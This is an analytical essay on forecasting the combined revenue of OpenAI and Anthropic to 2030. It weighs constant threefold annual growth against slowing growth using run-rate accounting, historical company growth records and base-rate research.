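# Projecting AI lab revenue to 2030: constant tripling versus slowing growth

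## What is being projected, and how fast revenue has grown

AI labs are companies that develop frontier AI models, the most capable of their day, and sell access to them. The main ones are OpenAI and Anthropic. Forecasters who want to know how far AI will advance by the end of the decade often start by estimating how much these labs could earn in 2030, and so how much they could spend on computing. The labs have grown so fast that these estimates depend far more on the assumed growth rate than on current revenue. After four years, revenue is 16 times as large if it doubles every year and 81 times as large if it triples every year.

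Models of AI progress use revenue projections because labs improve their systems partly by using more computing power, which they pay for with money from customers or from investors who expect customers to follow. OpenAI's cloud bill for 2025 was on course to exceed $15 billion, according to *Introducing the AI Companies Data Hub* (2025), a guide to the financial data collected by the research institute Epoch AI. *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), also written for Epoch AI, describes a loop in which better AI brings in revenue, revenue buys computing power, and computing power makes better AI. A model that overestimates 2030 revenue will therefore overestimate how much computing power labs can buy, and will tend to predict more capable systems too early. Revenue is also a rough measure of how useful AI systems already are. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting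 group, has proposed a model that relates AI revenue to the automation of coding and of AI research.

OpenAI and Anthropic are not the whole industry, though they make up most of the frontier market. Exponential View, a research newsletter, estimated that generative AI as a whole was earning around $175 billion a year as of June 2026. Every other dedicated model developer was below $1 billion a year at last report, You and Bye note. (The word "dedicated" leaves out diversified companies such as Google.)

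### Run rate, recognised revenue and growth

Most of the revenue figures that circulate about the labs are run rates, meaning revenue over a recent short period scaled up to a full year. A company that takes in $1 billion in a month has a run rate of $12 billion. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* that the period can be a quarter, a month or even a single day. Recognised revenue is what a company books for a completed period under accounting rules, which for American companies are the generally accepted accounting principles (GAAP).

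Recognised revenue and run rate differ widely when a company grows quickly. Anthropic's recognised revenue for 2025 was nearly $4.6 billion, according to a prospectus seen by Reuters and cited by Mills (2026) in *Scoop*. Its run rate at the end of that year was about $9 billion. The run rate is higher because it reflects only the last weeks of December, while the year's total includes January, when the company was earning at a rate of about $1 billion a year.

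The gap between run rate and annual revenue widens as growth speeds up. If revenue grows smoothly, the run rate on 31 December divided by that year's revenue equals the log growth rate (defined below) over one minus the reciprocal of the growth factor. This ratio is 1.10 / (1 − 1/3), or about 1.65, for a lab that triples every year, but only 1.14 for a company growing 30% a year. "Revenue in 2030" can mean either quantity, so a comparison of forecasts has to use the same definition throughout, especially when growth is fast.

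The growth factor is revenue divided by revenue one year earlier. Tripling is a growth factor of 3, or growth of 200%. A company that triples its revenue in a year at a steady rate grows about 32% a quarter (the fourth root of 3 is 1.316) or 9.6% a month (the twelfth root is 1.096). Readers can compare quarterly or monthly reports with these rates. For example, a lab that grows 20% a quarter for a year has a growth factor of about 2.1, well short of tripling.

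The log growth rate is the natural logarithm of the annual growth factor. It is about 1.10 per year for tripling (ln 3) and about 0.69 for doubling (ln 2). Forecasters like it because they can add log rates across years instead of multiplying growth factors. For example, a year of tripling followed by a year of doubling multiplies revenue by 6, and the two log rates sum to ln 6, or about 1.79. Forecasters can also describe slowing growth simply, by how long the log rate takes to halve.

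### How the two labs count

*Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (Ehsan, 2026) gives Anthropic's formula for its run rate, taken from the registration statement (S-1) that the company filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public. Anthropic multiplies the last 28 days of consumption fees, which customers pay based on how much they use, by 13. It then adds one month of subscription fees multiplied by 12. Thirteen 28-day periods make 364 days, or about a year. As a hypothetical example, $5 billion of consumption fees in 28 days and $1 billion of monthly subscription fees would give $65 billion plus $12 billion, a run rate of $77 billion.

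The multiplier also magnifies temporary changes in usage. If one customer's large project adds $100 million of usage inside the window, the run rate rises by $1.3 billion, even if that customer never comes back. Anthropic cautions in the filing that the figure can swing with holiday usage, that it can include amounts from customers later found to have broken the company's usage policies, and that nobody has independently verified it.

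OpenAI declined to tell Forlini how it calculates its run rate. *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) describes a method roughly similar to Anthropic's, which combines revenue from active subscriptions with a yearly projection of usage based on recent data. Outsiders can't tell how closely the two methods match without knowing the period the usage data covers and the multipliers OpenAI applies.

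Sales through cloud companies create a larger difference. Many businesses buy Claude or GPT models from a cloud provider rather than from the lab, and the provider keeps a cut. Anthropic books these sales gross. If a customer pays $100, Anthropic can record the whole $100 as revenue and list the provider's cut as an expense (Mills 2026, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, drawing on the accounting professor Francine McKenna). OpenAI books certain partner sales net, recording only its own share of the $100. Both treatments comply with GAAP. The choice depends on how a company sees its role in the sale, including who controls the customer relationship and who is responsible for delivering the product.

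The difference caused confusion in the autumn of 2026. *OpenAI's Revenue Run Rate Tops $40 Billion as IPO Nears* (PYMNTS, 2026) put the company's run rate slightly above $40 billion in mid-August. At the end of September, Mills reported almost $70 billion, which looked like a rise of about 75% in six weeks. A correction on 8 October put the run rate at $50 billion. OpenAI had "grossed up" its number because investors wanted a figure they could compare with Anthropic's. Measured in the usual way, the rise since August was closer to 25%.

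Most forecasts use the sum of the two labs' run rates, which is imperfect because it adds a net figure for OpenAI to a gross one for Anthropic. At the end of September the published figures were about $50 billion for OpenAI and $71 billion for Anthropic, or $121 billion together. Putting OpenAI on a gross basis raises the total to about $141 billion and makes the two companies almost equal in size. The error is modest for a projection to 2030, because revenue that triples every year would grow from $121 billion to $141 billion in less than two months.

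Anthropic's share of the combined revenue has risen from about a sixth at the start of 2025 to about three fifths in late 2026. As a result, a growing portion of the combined figure is money that cloud providers keep, and its growth somewhat overstates the growth in what the labs receive. Net revenue would be a better measure of what labs can spend on computing.

### The record from 2024 to late 2026

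You and Bye put the combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic at $2.1 billion at the start of 2024, $6.5 billion a year later, $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by August 2026. Revenue grew 3.1-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. Their figure for 2026, 7.5-fold, is annualised from 3.5-fold growth over about seven and a half months. In log terms, the three rates are 1.13, 1.55 and 2.01 per year, so growth sped up in both 2025 and 2026, each time from a much larger base.

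The 2026 factor is the least reliable of the three because it extrapolates from part of a year to the whole and depends heavily on the first quarter. You and Bye warn that the dates and amounts behind such reports are too uncertain to take the calculations literally.

Newer figures are available for both labs. The second amendment to Anthropic's S-1, which the regulator accepted on 10 November, gives a run rate of about $81 billion on 31 October. Ehsan calculates that it was about $71 billion a month earlier. A press report in September had put it above $100 billion, but the filing is more reliable. Recognised revenue also supports the filing's figure. Anthropic booked $16.96 billion in the third quarter, or about $68 billion annualised, which is consistent with the run rates of $65 billion reported for the end of July and $71 billion for the end of September.

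OpenAI has no filing because it is still private. The newest figure, which Forlini takes from *The Wall Street Journal* and its anonymous sources, is roughly $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months before and about 20% below what the company had expected internally. At least the September figure has some support. KSL's *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated* reports that a person familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI had given investors a figure of almost $50 billion for that month.

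| Date | OpenAI run rate | Anthropic run rate | Combined | Annualised growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2024 | – | – | $2.1B | – |
| Start of 2025 | $5B | $1B | $6.5B | 3.1 (during 2024) |
| Start of 2026 | about $20B | $9B | $30B | 4.7 (during 2025) |
| August 2026 | over $40B | over $65B (end of July) | $105B | 7.5 (since start of 2026) |
| Latest | about $50B (end of November) | about $81B (31 October) | about $131B | about 5.9 (since start of 2026) |

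The combined figures through August 2026 come from You and Bye. The separate figures come from several reports with different dates and rounding, so the columns do not add up exactly. The last row adds the two newest figures. OpenAI's run rate barely moved between September and November, so $131 billion is a fair estimate for the end of October. That implies 4.4-fold growth in ten months, or 5.9-fold over a full year at the same pace.

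The two companies in the total grew at very different rates. Anthropic's run rate grew ninefold in the first ten months of 2026. OpenAI's grew about 2.5-fold in the first eleven, slightly slower than tripling each year, and all of that growth came before October. Part of Anthropic's growth came from catching up with OpenAI, which started out five times its size, so You and Bye prefer the combined figure. A customer who switches from ChatGPT to Claude adds to Anthropic's growth but adds little to the total.

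Anthropic's recognised revenue shows the same steep growth with less noise. *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a financial newsletter's reading of the S-1, reports quarterly revenue of $197 million at the end of 2024 and $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026. Third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, about 12 times the $1.38 billion of a year earlier. Quarter-on-quarter growth has slowed, to 47% in the third quarter, but is still above the 32% needed to triple revenue in a year.

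The two labs' combined run rate at least tripled in each full year on record, and it had already done so again in 2026 by August. But the record covers only two full years and most of a third, and it begins when the labs together earned about $2 billion a year, a small fraction of what they earn now.

There are two main ways to project revenue. A constant-growth curve uses the same growth factor every year, in this case 3, so it is a straight line on a log scale. In a decaying-growth curve, the growth factor falls over time, or as revenue rises, but revenue keeps growing.

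## The case for keeping growth constant at tripling

A constant-growth forecast needs only current revenue and a growth factor. With a factor of 3, revenue after *t* years is today's revenue times 3^*t*. The plainest reason to choose 3 is that OpenAI's annualised revenue has roughly tripled each year, from $2 billion in 2023 to $6 billion in 2024 and more than $20 billion in 2025, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says it could have grown even faster*. Its computing capacity also roughly tripled each year, from 0.2 gigawatts to 0.6 and then 1.9, and Sarah Friar, its chief financial officer, believes revenue would have grown even faster with more capacity.

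The case for constant tripling is that growth has been steady on a log scale, with no visible break in the recent figures. A forecaster who predicts a slowdown has to decide when it will start and how sharp it will be, and past revenue gives no basis for either choice. On this view, it is better to extend the trend until there is evidence of a slowdown.

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a report that Google DeepMind commissioned, defends this approach in general terms. Epoch AI's baseline is to look at how a quantity has grown recently, investigate the causes, and assume the growth will continue unless there is an obvious reason it can't. Epoch AI expects that growth to be exponential because a quantity grows exponentially when it grows in proportion to its current size, as economies and investments often do. A lab's revenue would fit this pattern if each dollar of it always paid for the same amount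 of new revenue. Forecasters could still disagree about what counts as an obvious reason, and one could cite the fact that growth slows at nearly every large company.

Tripling can even look cautious. The two labs' combined growth sped up in both 2025 and 2026, so tripling from now on would be a slowdown from the latest pace. But the acceleration also weakens the first premise, because it shows that growth has not been steady. A forecaster who extended the latest growth rate would use a factor well above 3.

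### Forecasts that use tripling

*AI in 2030* uses the revenue trend mainly to show that labs could afford the computing power it projects. In Epoch AI's summary, revenue triples each year and passes hundreds of billions of dollars before 2030. The chapter on investment gives the trend as two- to threefold a year, a range that becomes much wider when compounded, but even the low end supports the conclusion. The two labs' combined run rate was $30 billion at the start of 2026, and it would reach $480 billion four years later if it only doubled each year. The report therefore supports "hundreds of billions" better than it supports tripling.

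Tripling also appears in *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's April 2025 scenario in which AI systems take over AI research by the end of 2027. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) estimates the revenue of OpenBrain, the scenario's fictional leading lab, at $1 billion in 2023, $4 billion in 2024, $14 billion in 2025, $45 billion in 2026 and $140 billion in 2027. Dean describes this as growth of around 3x a year, but the growth factor falls each year, from 4 to 3.5, 3.2 and 3.1. He expected the trend to "slow down gradually" but stay near tripling through 2027, because customers would pay high prices for AI agents that could do a remote worker's job.

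Critics objected that Dean had extrapolated from only two points, OpenAI's revenue in 2023 and 2024. The objection is fair. Revenue quadrupled between those years, from $1 billion to $4 billion, so the slowdown from a factor of 4 towards 3 was Dean's judgement about the future rather than a trend in the data. The run rates at the end of those years did triple, from $2 billion to $6 billion, but Dean used revenue for whole years.

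Dean also cited work by the forecasting company FutureSearch on how a lab could reach a $100 billion run rate by mid-2027. FutureSearch's *OpenAI Revenue Projections to 2027* starts from the observation that the record time for a company to go from nothing to $100 billion has been falling by 40% per decade. It then breaks the total down by product. Consumer revenue grows from $3.8 billion to $14.5 billion and enterprise revenue from $2.3 billion to $17.4 billion, which together make up only about a third of the target. The projection of constant growth therefore depended on agents, a business that hardly existed yet, to supply the other two thirds within two years.

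*Comments on "AI 2027"*, a critique of the scenario, calls the $140 billion figure implausible because OpenAI was forecasting a little over $125 billion for 2029, two years later. Dean, posting online as romeo, answered similar criticism by explaining that *AI 2027* is a modal forecast, a description of one plausible course of events, in this case on the fast side. A median forecast, by contrast, is one that reality is as likely to exceed as to fall short of. He thought $140 billion might be conservative if AI capabilities advanced as they do in the scenario, but agreed that it was a poor median forecast without that condition. *AI 2027* is therefore weak support for tripling as a general expectation.

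The most aggressive extrapolation continues constant growth well past 2030. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecast of when AI will automate coding and research, puts frontier-lab revenue at about $20 billion, growing 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, revenue would reach $100 trillion around the end of 2031, a 5,000-fold increase in six years. If revenue tripled each year instead, the same increase would take nearly eight years, until 2033.

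Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters behind the model, makes a looser estimate in the part of the same post that gives his personal views. He says that extending revenue until it is most of the world economy points to the "Early 2030s", and he considers that date a decent proxy for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do almost everything. But he trusts this method less than the group's main model and gives it only "some weight". He would treat fourfold growth or more in 2026 as evidence for earlier AGI, and twofold or less as evidence for later AGI.

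The group as a whole is just as guarded. It finds "something silly" about the extrapolation, because every earlier fast-growing technology sector eventually levelled off. It argues that AI might be an exception, since in principle AI can do any kind of work. It still prefers to extrapolate AI capabilities rather than revenue, partly because revenue trends change so often and partly because nobody knows how much revenue would correspond to AGI.

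A few months later, a reader of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) asked the forecasters for Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenue run rates at the end of the year. Extending the trend lines gave $100 billion for Anthropic and $60 billion for OpenAI. The market seemed big enough for both figures, but the forecasters doubted that Anthropic could pull so far ahead with less computing power, because it would have to take capacity away from research and training or earn much higher margins. They offered no confident answer, but thought that growth might slow, at least at Anthropic.

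### Epoch AI's test for a break

To test whether the trend has a break, Epoch AI fitted two models to OpenAI's reported run rates from March 2023 to August 2025. The first was a single exponential, which is a straight line on a log scale. The second joined two exponentials with different growth rates, so the line could bend once.

The model with a bend always fits at least as well, because it can reproduce the single line by giving both segments the same slope. Epoch AI therefore compared the models using the Bayesian Information Criterion (BIC), a score that penalises extra parameters. The formula is

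BIC = *k* ln *n* − 2 ln *L*,

where *k* is the number of parameters, *n* is the number of data points, and *L* is the likelihood, which measures how probable the observed data are under the model when its parameters take their best values. The model with the lower score wins. A bend adds two parameters, a second growth rate and the date of the break, so it adds 2 ln *n* to the penalty. With 20 data points, to take a hypothetical number, that is about 6. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the bend has to cut the sum of squared errors by about 26% to make up for it.

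The model with a bend won, and the best date for the break was the end of 2023.

| Period | OpenAI's growth per year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March to 31 December 2023 | 13.8-fold | 9.5 to 20.0 |
| 31 December 2023 to 1 August 2025 | 3.2-fold | 3.0 to 3.4 |

Epoch AI obtained the intervals by bootstrapping. It drew 5,000 random samples from the data points, with repeats allowed, to see how much the growth rates varied across samples.

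The second row is the best statistical support for constant tripling. For 19 months, OpenAI's run rate stayed close to a line with a growth factor of 3.2. But the first row shows an earlier break in a record less than two and a half years long, when OpenAI's log growth rate fell by more than half, from 2.62 to 1.16 per year. The data can show only that there was no further break up to August 2025. Even that finding is limited, because Epoch AI compared just two models, and neither allowed growth to slow gradually.

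The narrow interval of 3.0 to 3.4 measures how precisely the data fix the growth rate during the period they cover, assuming that a single rate held throughout. It does not include the chance that the rate changes afterwards, which is the main risk in a forecast to 2030. The earlier segment shows how large that risk can be. The actual figure for August 2025 was $13 billion, but extending the 2023 line from $2 billion at the end of that year would have given a forecast of about $128 billion at the estimated 13.8-fold growth, and $71 billion at the bottom of that estimate's interval.

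The interval may be too narrow even for the period it covers. This kind of bootstrapping treats the data points as independent, but successive revenue figures are correlated. Most people who subscribe in March are still paying in April, so an unusually high month tends to be followed by another. Small differences in the growth rate also compound. After five years, revenue that grows 3.4x a year is almost 1.9 times as large as revenue that grows 3.0x a year from the same starting point.

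OpenAI's results since August 2025 allow a small out-of-sample test. Starting from $13 billion and growing 3.2-fold a year, the run rate should have reached about $50 billion at the end of September 2026. This almost exactly matches the reported figure, which FutureSearch uses as the starting point for a newer forecast. Two months later, the projection had risen to $61 billion, or $56 billion to $66 billion for growth factors between 3.0 and 3.4, but the reported run rate was still about $50 billion.

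The close match in September was partly due to timing. FutureSearch estimates third-quarter growth at roughly 70%, which implies a run rate of about $29 billion at the end of June, when the trend line was at $38 billion. OpenAI's revenue has been moving in jumps around the trend, so two flat months are not enough to refute it, but they do show that the interval does not indicate how large forecasting errors can be, even little more than a year ahead.

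### Which line to extend

Anthropic's growth creates a different problem for the method. In February 2026, the company put its run rate at $14 billion and said it had grown more than tenfold in each of the past three years. It then announced that it had passed $30 billion in April and $47 billion in May (statements collected in Willison, 2026). If a steady trend justifies projecting threefold growth for OpenAI, it also justifies projecting tenfold growth for Anthropic. World GDP is about $120 trillion, according to Fortune's *Anthropic wants investors to believe its market is worth $30 trillion* (2026). Growing tenfold a year from $9 billion at the end of 2025, Anthropic's revenue alone would match world GDP in early 2030.

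Forecasters can avoid this result by using the two labs' combined revenue, as You and Bye do, but if each lab grows at a different constant rate, their combined revenue does not grow at a constant rate. Suppose OpenAI keeps tripling each year from $20 billion and Anthropic keeps growing tenfold from $9 billion. Their combined revenue then grows 5.2-fold in the first year and 7.2-fold in the second, and the factor approaches 10 as Anthropic's share of the total grows. For the total to triple each year, at least one lab has to fall below its past trend.

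Supporters of tripling say a forecaster should not predict a slowdown before it appears in the data. Expecting Anthropic's growth to slow is sensible, but it is a prediction of that kind, so the choice of 3 as the growth factor for total revenue rests on judgement as well as past data.

### The size of the world economy

If combined revenue tripled every year, it would still reach the size of today's world economy, though later than with tenfold growth. You and Bye calculate that this would take about six years, and they do not consider it a reasonable forecast. The newest figures give nearly the same result. Going from $131 billion to $120 trillion is 916-fold growth, which would take 6.2 years (ln 916 divided by ln 3) and end in early 2033.

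Comparing lab revenue with GDP is imprecise because GDP counts only the value added at each stage of production, while a lab's revenue also covers what it pays for chips, electricity and other supplies. The labs could also make the economy much larger. You and Bye leave open whether growth will slow within six years or AI will have dramatically reshaped the economy by then. They add that if the trend holds, the top labs are less than four years from matching the amount by which the world economy now grows in a year.

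A supporter of constant tripling can accept that the trend must eventually fail and still use it to project revenue for 2030, because revenue would still have a lot of room to grow. If tripling would bring revenue to the size of the world economy in early 2033, revenue would be about 4% of world GDP (a twenty-seventh) at the start of 2030 and 11% (a ninth) a year later.

A logistic curve makes this reply more precise. It grows almost exponentially at first and then levels off at a ceiling. If growth begins at tripling, the log growth rate at any later time is

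1.10 × (1 − revenue / ceiling).

If the only ceiling on the labs' revenue were the size of the whole world economy, revenue would still be growing 2.9-fold a year at the start of 2030 and 2.7-fold at the end, so constant tripling would be a good approximation for the whole period. With a ceiling of $3 trillion, growth would fall to 1.7-fold a year by late summer 2029 and to about 1.2-fold by the end of 2030.

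These two curves are nearly impossible to tell apart today. At $131 billion, the first gives a growth factor of 3.0 and the second 2.9, a difference far smaller than the errors in the revenue reports. So the reply holds only if the ceiling is very high, and a steady revenue trend so far is not evidence of a high ceiling.

Anthropic's own estimate of its market is large enough to allow tripling through 2030. Fortune reports, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, that the company planned to tell investors its total addressable market was over $30 trillion a year. If their revenue kept tripling, the two labs together would not reach that level until late 2031. But a total addressable market is the revenue a company would earn if it captured every possible sale, and companies use the figure to attract investors. It is weak evidence that customers will spend trillions by 2030.

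The AI Futures Project's rule of thumb is to expect a trend to continue for about as long as it has lasted so far. The group proposed the rule for trends in AI benchmarks, but it can also be applied to revenue. OpenAI's current revenue trend began with the break at the end of 2023, so it has lasted about three years and, by this rule, should last until roughly the end of 2029. That falls just short of covering the projection period, and the rule gives only a rough central guess.

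OpenAI itself has projected slower growth than annual tripling. In February 2026 it was projecting revenue of just over $280 billion in 2030, according to a person familiar with the matter (Fortune, 2026). A run rate of $20 billion at the end of 2025 would pass $280 billion in the spring of 2028 if it tripled every year. OpenAI could reach that figure in 2030 with revenue growing by less than 100% a year.

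## The case for growth that slows as firms get larger

Start-ups' growth rates usually fall as their revenue rises, and some forecasters think we should expect the same of AI labs by default. OpenAI itself expects its growth to slow. After Kokotajlo described his revenue extrapolation in December 2025, a reader asked why he trusted it less than the AI Futures Project's main model. One of the group's forecasters replied that a straight line on a log scale, which means a constant growth rate, is a bad starting assumption because start-ups' growth usually slows a lot as they get larger.

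Supporters of constant tripling think anyone who predicts a slowdown has to prove it, while supporters of slowing growth want evidence that the labs are unlike earlier companies before they predict that growth will not slow.

Investors call this second kind of reasoning the outside view. It starts from a base rate, which is how often something has happened in a comparable group of past cases. The inside view works from the details of the case itself, such as a lab's products and customers. *The Base Rate Book*, which Michael Mauboussin, Dan Callahan and Darius Majd wrote for the bank Credit Suisse in 2016, collects base rates for company results and explains how to combine the two views. According to a summary by the investing site Moontower, the book's premise is that most forecasts are too optimistic and too narrow because forecasters neglect the outside view.

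This reasoning leads You and Bye to expect frontier AI growth to fall from 3x a year to 2x, then to 50% a year, and finally to the 20–30% of today's mature technology giants. Growth slows as the labs run out of easy technical improvements, their products mature, and most of the likely customers have already signed up. They call this a natural thing to think in advance, though they were astonished to see growth speed up in 2026 instead.

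*The tables have turned on AI sceptics* makes the argument more bluntly, comparing revenue extrapolation to a joke chart from *The Economist* that predicts when the first 14-bladed razor will arrive. It says that extending a trend without a causal explanation of why it will continue "is not empiricism! It is mysticism!" The demand for a causal explanation is fair, but it applies equally to a forecast of slower growth. Slowing growth at other companies is also a pattern, and it is little help in forecasting the labs' growth without some account of why those companies slowed.

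### Earlier fast-growing companies

In October 2025, Greg Burnham of Epoch AI compared OpenAI's revenue targets with the past growth of US companies. He could find only seven whose annual sales had grown from $10 billion to $100 billion within ten years during the past half-century, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI needs new scaling laws for both its AI models*. Tesla and Meta were the fastest, at seven years each, while Google took ten. Epoch AI's chart also includes Amazon, Apple and Nvidia, as Mordi notes in *OpenAI and Anthropic set to outrun Big Tech*.

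OpenAI was aiming to increase its annual revenue from $13 billion in 2025 to $100 billion in 2028 or 2029. That would have been a record by a wide margin, yet it required growth of only 67% to 97% a year. Tesla and Meta averaged about 39% a year over the seven years they took to grow roughly tenfold. A company that tripled its revenue every year would grow tenfold in 25 months.

A list of companies that reached $100 billion in annual revenue leaves out those that grew quickly and then stalled. Moderna and Cheniere Energy both reached $10 billion quickly, but neither has passed $40 billion. Moderna's sales came almost entirely from one Covid-19 vaccine. Cheniere exports liquefied natural gas, so its sales depend on how many plants it has built and on the price of gas. A forecast for a company with $10 billion in revenue has to allow for outcomes like these as well as for growth like Meta's.

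The search also covered only American companies, and the fastest earlier case may be Chinese. FutureSearch compiled how long five large technology companies took to grow from $1 billion to $100 billion in revenue. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, took six years, so it must have grown from $10 billion to $100 billion in less than that.

| Company | From $1B to $100B | Years | Average growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|
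| Microsoft | 1990–2018 | 28 | 1.2 |
| Amazon | 1997–2015 | 18 | 1.3 |
| Google | 2003–2017 | 14 | 1.4 |
| Facebook | 2009–2021 | 12 | 1.5 |
| ByteDance | 2017–2023 | 6 | 2.2 |
| Constant tripling | – | 4.2 | 3.0 |

(FutureSearch counts 11 years for Facebook, but the dates it gives are 12 years apart.)

None of the five companies came close to averaging a growth factor of 3 a year. But each grew faster than the one before, and from this FutureSearch estimates that the time needed to grow from $1 billion to $100 billion in revenue has been falling by about 40% per decade. If that trend has continued since ByteDance, then a company that passed $1 billion in 2023, as OpenAI did, would need about 4.4 years to reach $100 billion, with an average growth factor of 2.8 a year. A forecaster who adjusts the base rate for this trend would therefore project something near tripling, at least up to $100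 billion. The evidence for this is thin, because it rests on five companies picked for their success and on one very fast case at the end. Still, it shows that the historical record is mixed and that a base rate taken from companies of the 1990s may be badly out of date.

Nvidia, which designs most of the chips the labs use, is the nearest precedent for fast growth at a large size. It reported revenue of $27 billion for the fiscal year that ended in January 2023, then $61 billion and $130 billion for the next two. It rose from 152nd place in the Fortune 500 in 2023 to 31st in 2025, as Heimer notes in *Nvidia says it has visibility to a half a trillion dollars* (2025). Nvidia's growth from that base shows that size alone doesn't limit a company to growing 30% or 40% a year, though its revenue roughly doubled each year rather than tripling. Nvidia is also a poor independent check on the labs,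 since much of its growth came from the same AI boom, including the labs' own demand for chips.

By the spring of 2026, people looking for a precedent for Anthropic's growth were no longer finding one. Anthropic had added $21 billion to its run rate in about a quarter. Axios' *Anthropic's unprecedented growth* (2026) describes a search for a company, in any industry or era, that had increased its revenue as quickly at Anthropic's size without relying on acquisitions. Google's revenue rose from about $400 million in 2002 to $6 billion in 2005, or about 2.5-fold a year. Zoom's roughly quadrupled during the pandemic. The data company Snowflake was growing more than 100% a year when it went public, but from a run rate of only a little over $400 million.

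The labs have since gone further, with their combined run rate passing $10 billion in the first half of 2025 and $100 billion by August 2026. Anthropic's alone rose from $9 billion to $81 billion in ten months, almost the tenfold increase that took Tesla and Meta seven years. Comparing run rates with full-year sales favors a fast-growing company, but this effect is far too small to explain the gap.

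OpenAI's recent growth weakens the case for using the historical record to dismiss high forecasts. The technology writer John Battelle (2025) called OpenAI's projection of $129 billion for 2029 "fantasy" because revenue would have to more than double every year for five years, from less than $4 billion in 2024. He compared this with the growth of Google, the fastest-growing technology company of its time. OpenAI's run rate was about $50 billion in November 2026, so it now needs to grow only about 45% a year to reach $129 billion. The part of the projection that looked most absurd in 2025 has already happened, though OpenAI may still fall short.

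### Research on how long fast growth lasts

Individual success stories are a small and biased sample, so it helps to look at research on larger groups of companies. *The Base Rate Book* covers the sales growth of the top 1,000 global companies by market value since 1950. As Chong (2022) explains in *A World of Accelerating Growth*, growth of 20% or more a year for ten years was rare, even among companies that started with little revenue. This sample already leans towards winners because it includes only large, valuable companies. O'Reilly's *Forecasting Growth*, a finance textbook chapter, similarly advises investors that few firms sustain exceptional growth for more than five years.

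The labs are growing much faster than these thresholds. Ten years of 20% growth multiplies revenue by 6.2, while two years of tripling multiplies it by 9. The labs' combined run rate has already risen about 62-fold since the start of 2024. If it stayed at $131 billion until the start of 2034, its growth would still average 51% a year over the decade. The labs will therefore almost certainly end up among the rare companies in such a table, and a forecaster can't use the table to predict whether they will stop growing next year or in 2031.

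*The Level and Persistence of Growth Rates* (Chan, Karceski and Lakonishok, 2003), the best-known academic study, tested persistence more directly by analysing long-term growth across a broad range of US stocks. It found that relatively few firms had grown at high rates, and that long-term earnings growth persisted no more than chance would produce. If every company had an even chance of beating the median growth rate each year, about 3% (one in 32) would beat it five years in a row and look like reliable growers. The study also found that stock analysts' growth forecasts were too optimistic and added little predictive power.

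This result is weaker evidence about the labs than it first appears. Earnings are revenue minus costs, so they vary far more than revenue, and a company can have steady sales growth and erratic profits. Chan and his co-authors also found more persistent growth in industries that spend heavily on research and development, as the labs do. Still, if professional analysts with access to company managers could rarely pick out the firms that would keep growing, a forecaster should be modest about having found two of them.

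Venture investors, who work with companies closer to the labs in age and growth rate, have a rule of thumb that each year's growth rate tends to be 15–20% lower than the previous year's, in relative terms. Rory O'Driscoll, an investor at Scale Venture Partners, uses this rule but concedes that it has exceptions. He has seen growth rates fall more slowly, stay roughly flat and even rise at scale. His firm is less cautious on another page, where it calls declining growth "a universal law for startups", though one whose speed varies.

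The rule implies a gentle slowdown. A company that triples its revenue in one year (200% growth) would grow 160–170% the next year and would still be growing 82–104% four years after the tripling. Someone can therefore accept that growth always slows and still expect the labs to roughly double their revenue in 2030. Whether that expectation is reasonable depends on what makes growth slow.

### Three causes of slower growth

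Growth can slow because a market fills up or because size itself makes further growth harder. It can also fall after a forecaster selects firms that have recently grown fast. These three explanations imply different growth curves, but people tend to conflate them because all three produce falling growth rates in historical data.

Companies picked because they grew fast tend to grow more slowly afterward, even if the companies themselves don't change. This is called regression to the mean. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 companies, 100 are strong and have a 50% chance of tripling their revenue in any year, while the other 900 are ordinary and have a 5% chance. After one year, 50 strong companies and 45 ordinary ones have tripled. If a forecaster studies only those 95, every company in the sample has tripled. The next year, on average, 25 of the strong companies and two of the ordinary ones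 triple again, or 29% of the sample. The companies are as good as they were before, but luck played a large part in the first year's results.

| Years of tripling in a row | Companies left | Share that are strong | Chance of tripling again |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 | 53% | 29% |
| 2 | 27 | 92% | 46% |
| 3 | 13 | 99% | 50% |

Growth drops immediately after the selection to the company's own typical rate and then stays there, so the curve bends once on a log scale and is otherwise straight. The expected drop is smaller for companies with a long record, as the table shows, because nearly all the survivors by the third year are strong companies. Even a company known to be strong has only a one in 16 chance of tripling four more times in a row.

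Statisticians often write the same idea as a formula. The best guess for future growth is the group average plus *r* times the gap between the company's recent growth and that average, where *r* is the correlation between growth in one period and the next. If the average is 10%, recent growth is 200% and *r* is 0.5, the forecast is 105%. Projecting constant growth means assuming that *r* is 1, and therefore that luck played no part in the recent figures.

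Luck probably explains a good deal of either lab's growth, since one well-timed model release can win customers from a rival. Adding the two labs together removes most of that luck, but not the luck of the industry as a whole. People are debating AI revenue, rather than revenue from some other technology that looked promising in 2022, because AI took off. Still, the labs have had more than two years of growth at or above tripling, so regression to the mean is probably the weakest of the three reasons to expect their combined growth to slow.

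In a market that fills up, by contrast, growth roughly follows the logistic curve described earlier, so it can stay high for years and then drop sharply once few potential customers are left. For example, most organisations that needed video meetings in 2020 bought them within months, and Zoom's annual growth was in single digits within two years of the boom. Scale Venture Partners similarly tells start-ups that success in a small market uses up the supply of customers sooner.

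This kind of slowdown can reverse if the company finds a new market. You and Bye note that growth curves are often S-curves stacked on top of each other, and they see signs of this in OpenAI's history. ChatGPT and GPT-4 drove the fast growth of 2023, which then slowed to tripling. Late in 2025, coding agents became good enough to set off another surge, opening a market that chatbots had barely reached. If each new level of capability has its own S-curve, total revenue can keep growing rapidly even as each product matures. If people are gradually adopting "AI" as one thing, revenue will level off across the whole industry. Historical data on companies with one main product can't show which of these is happening.

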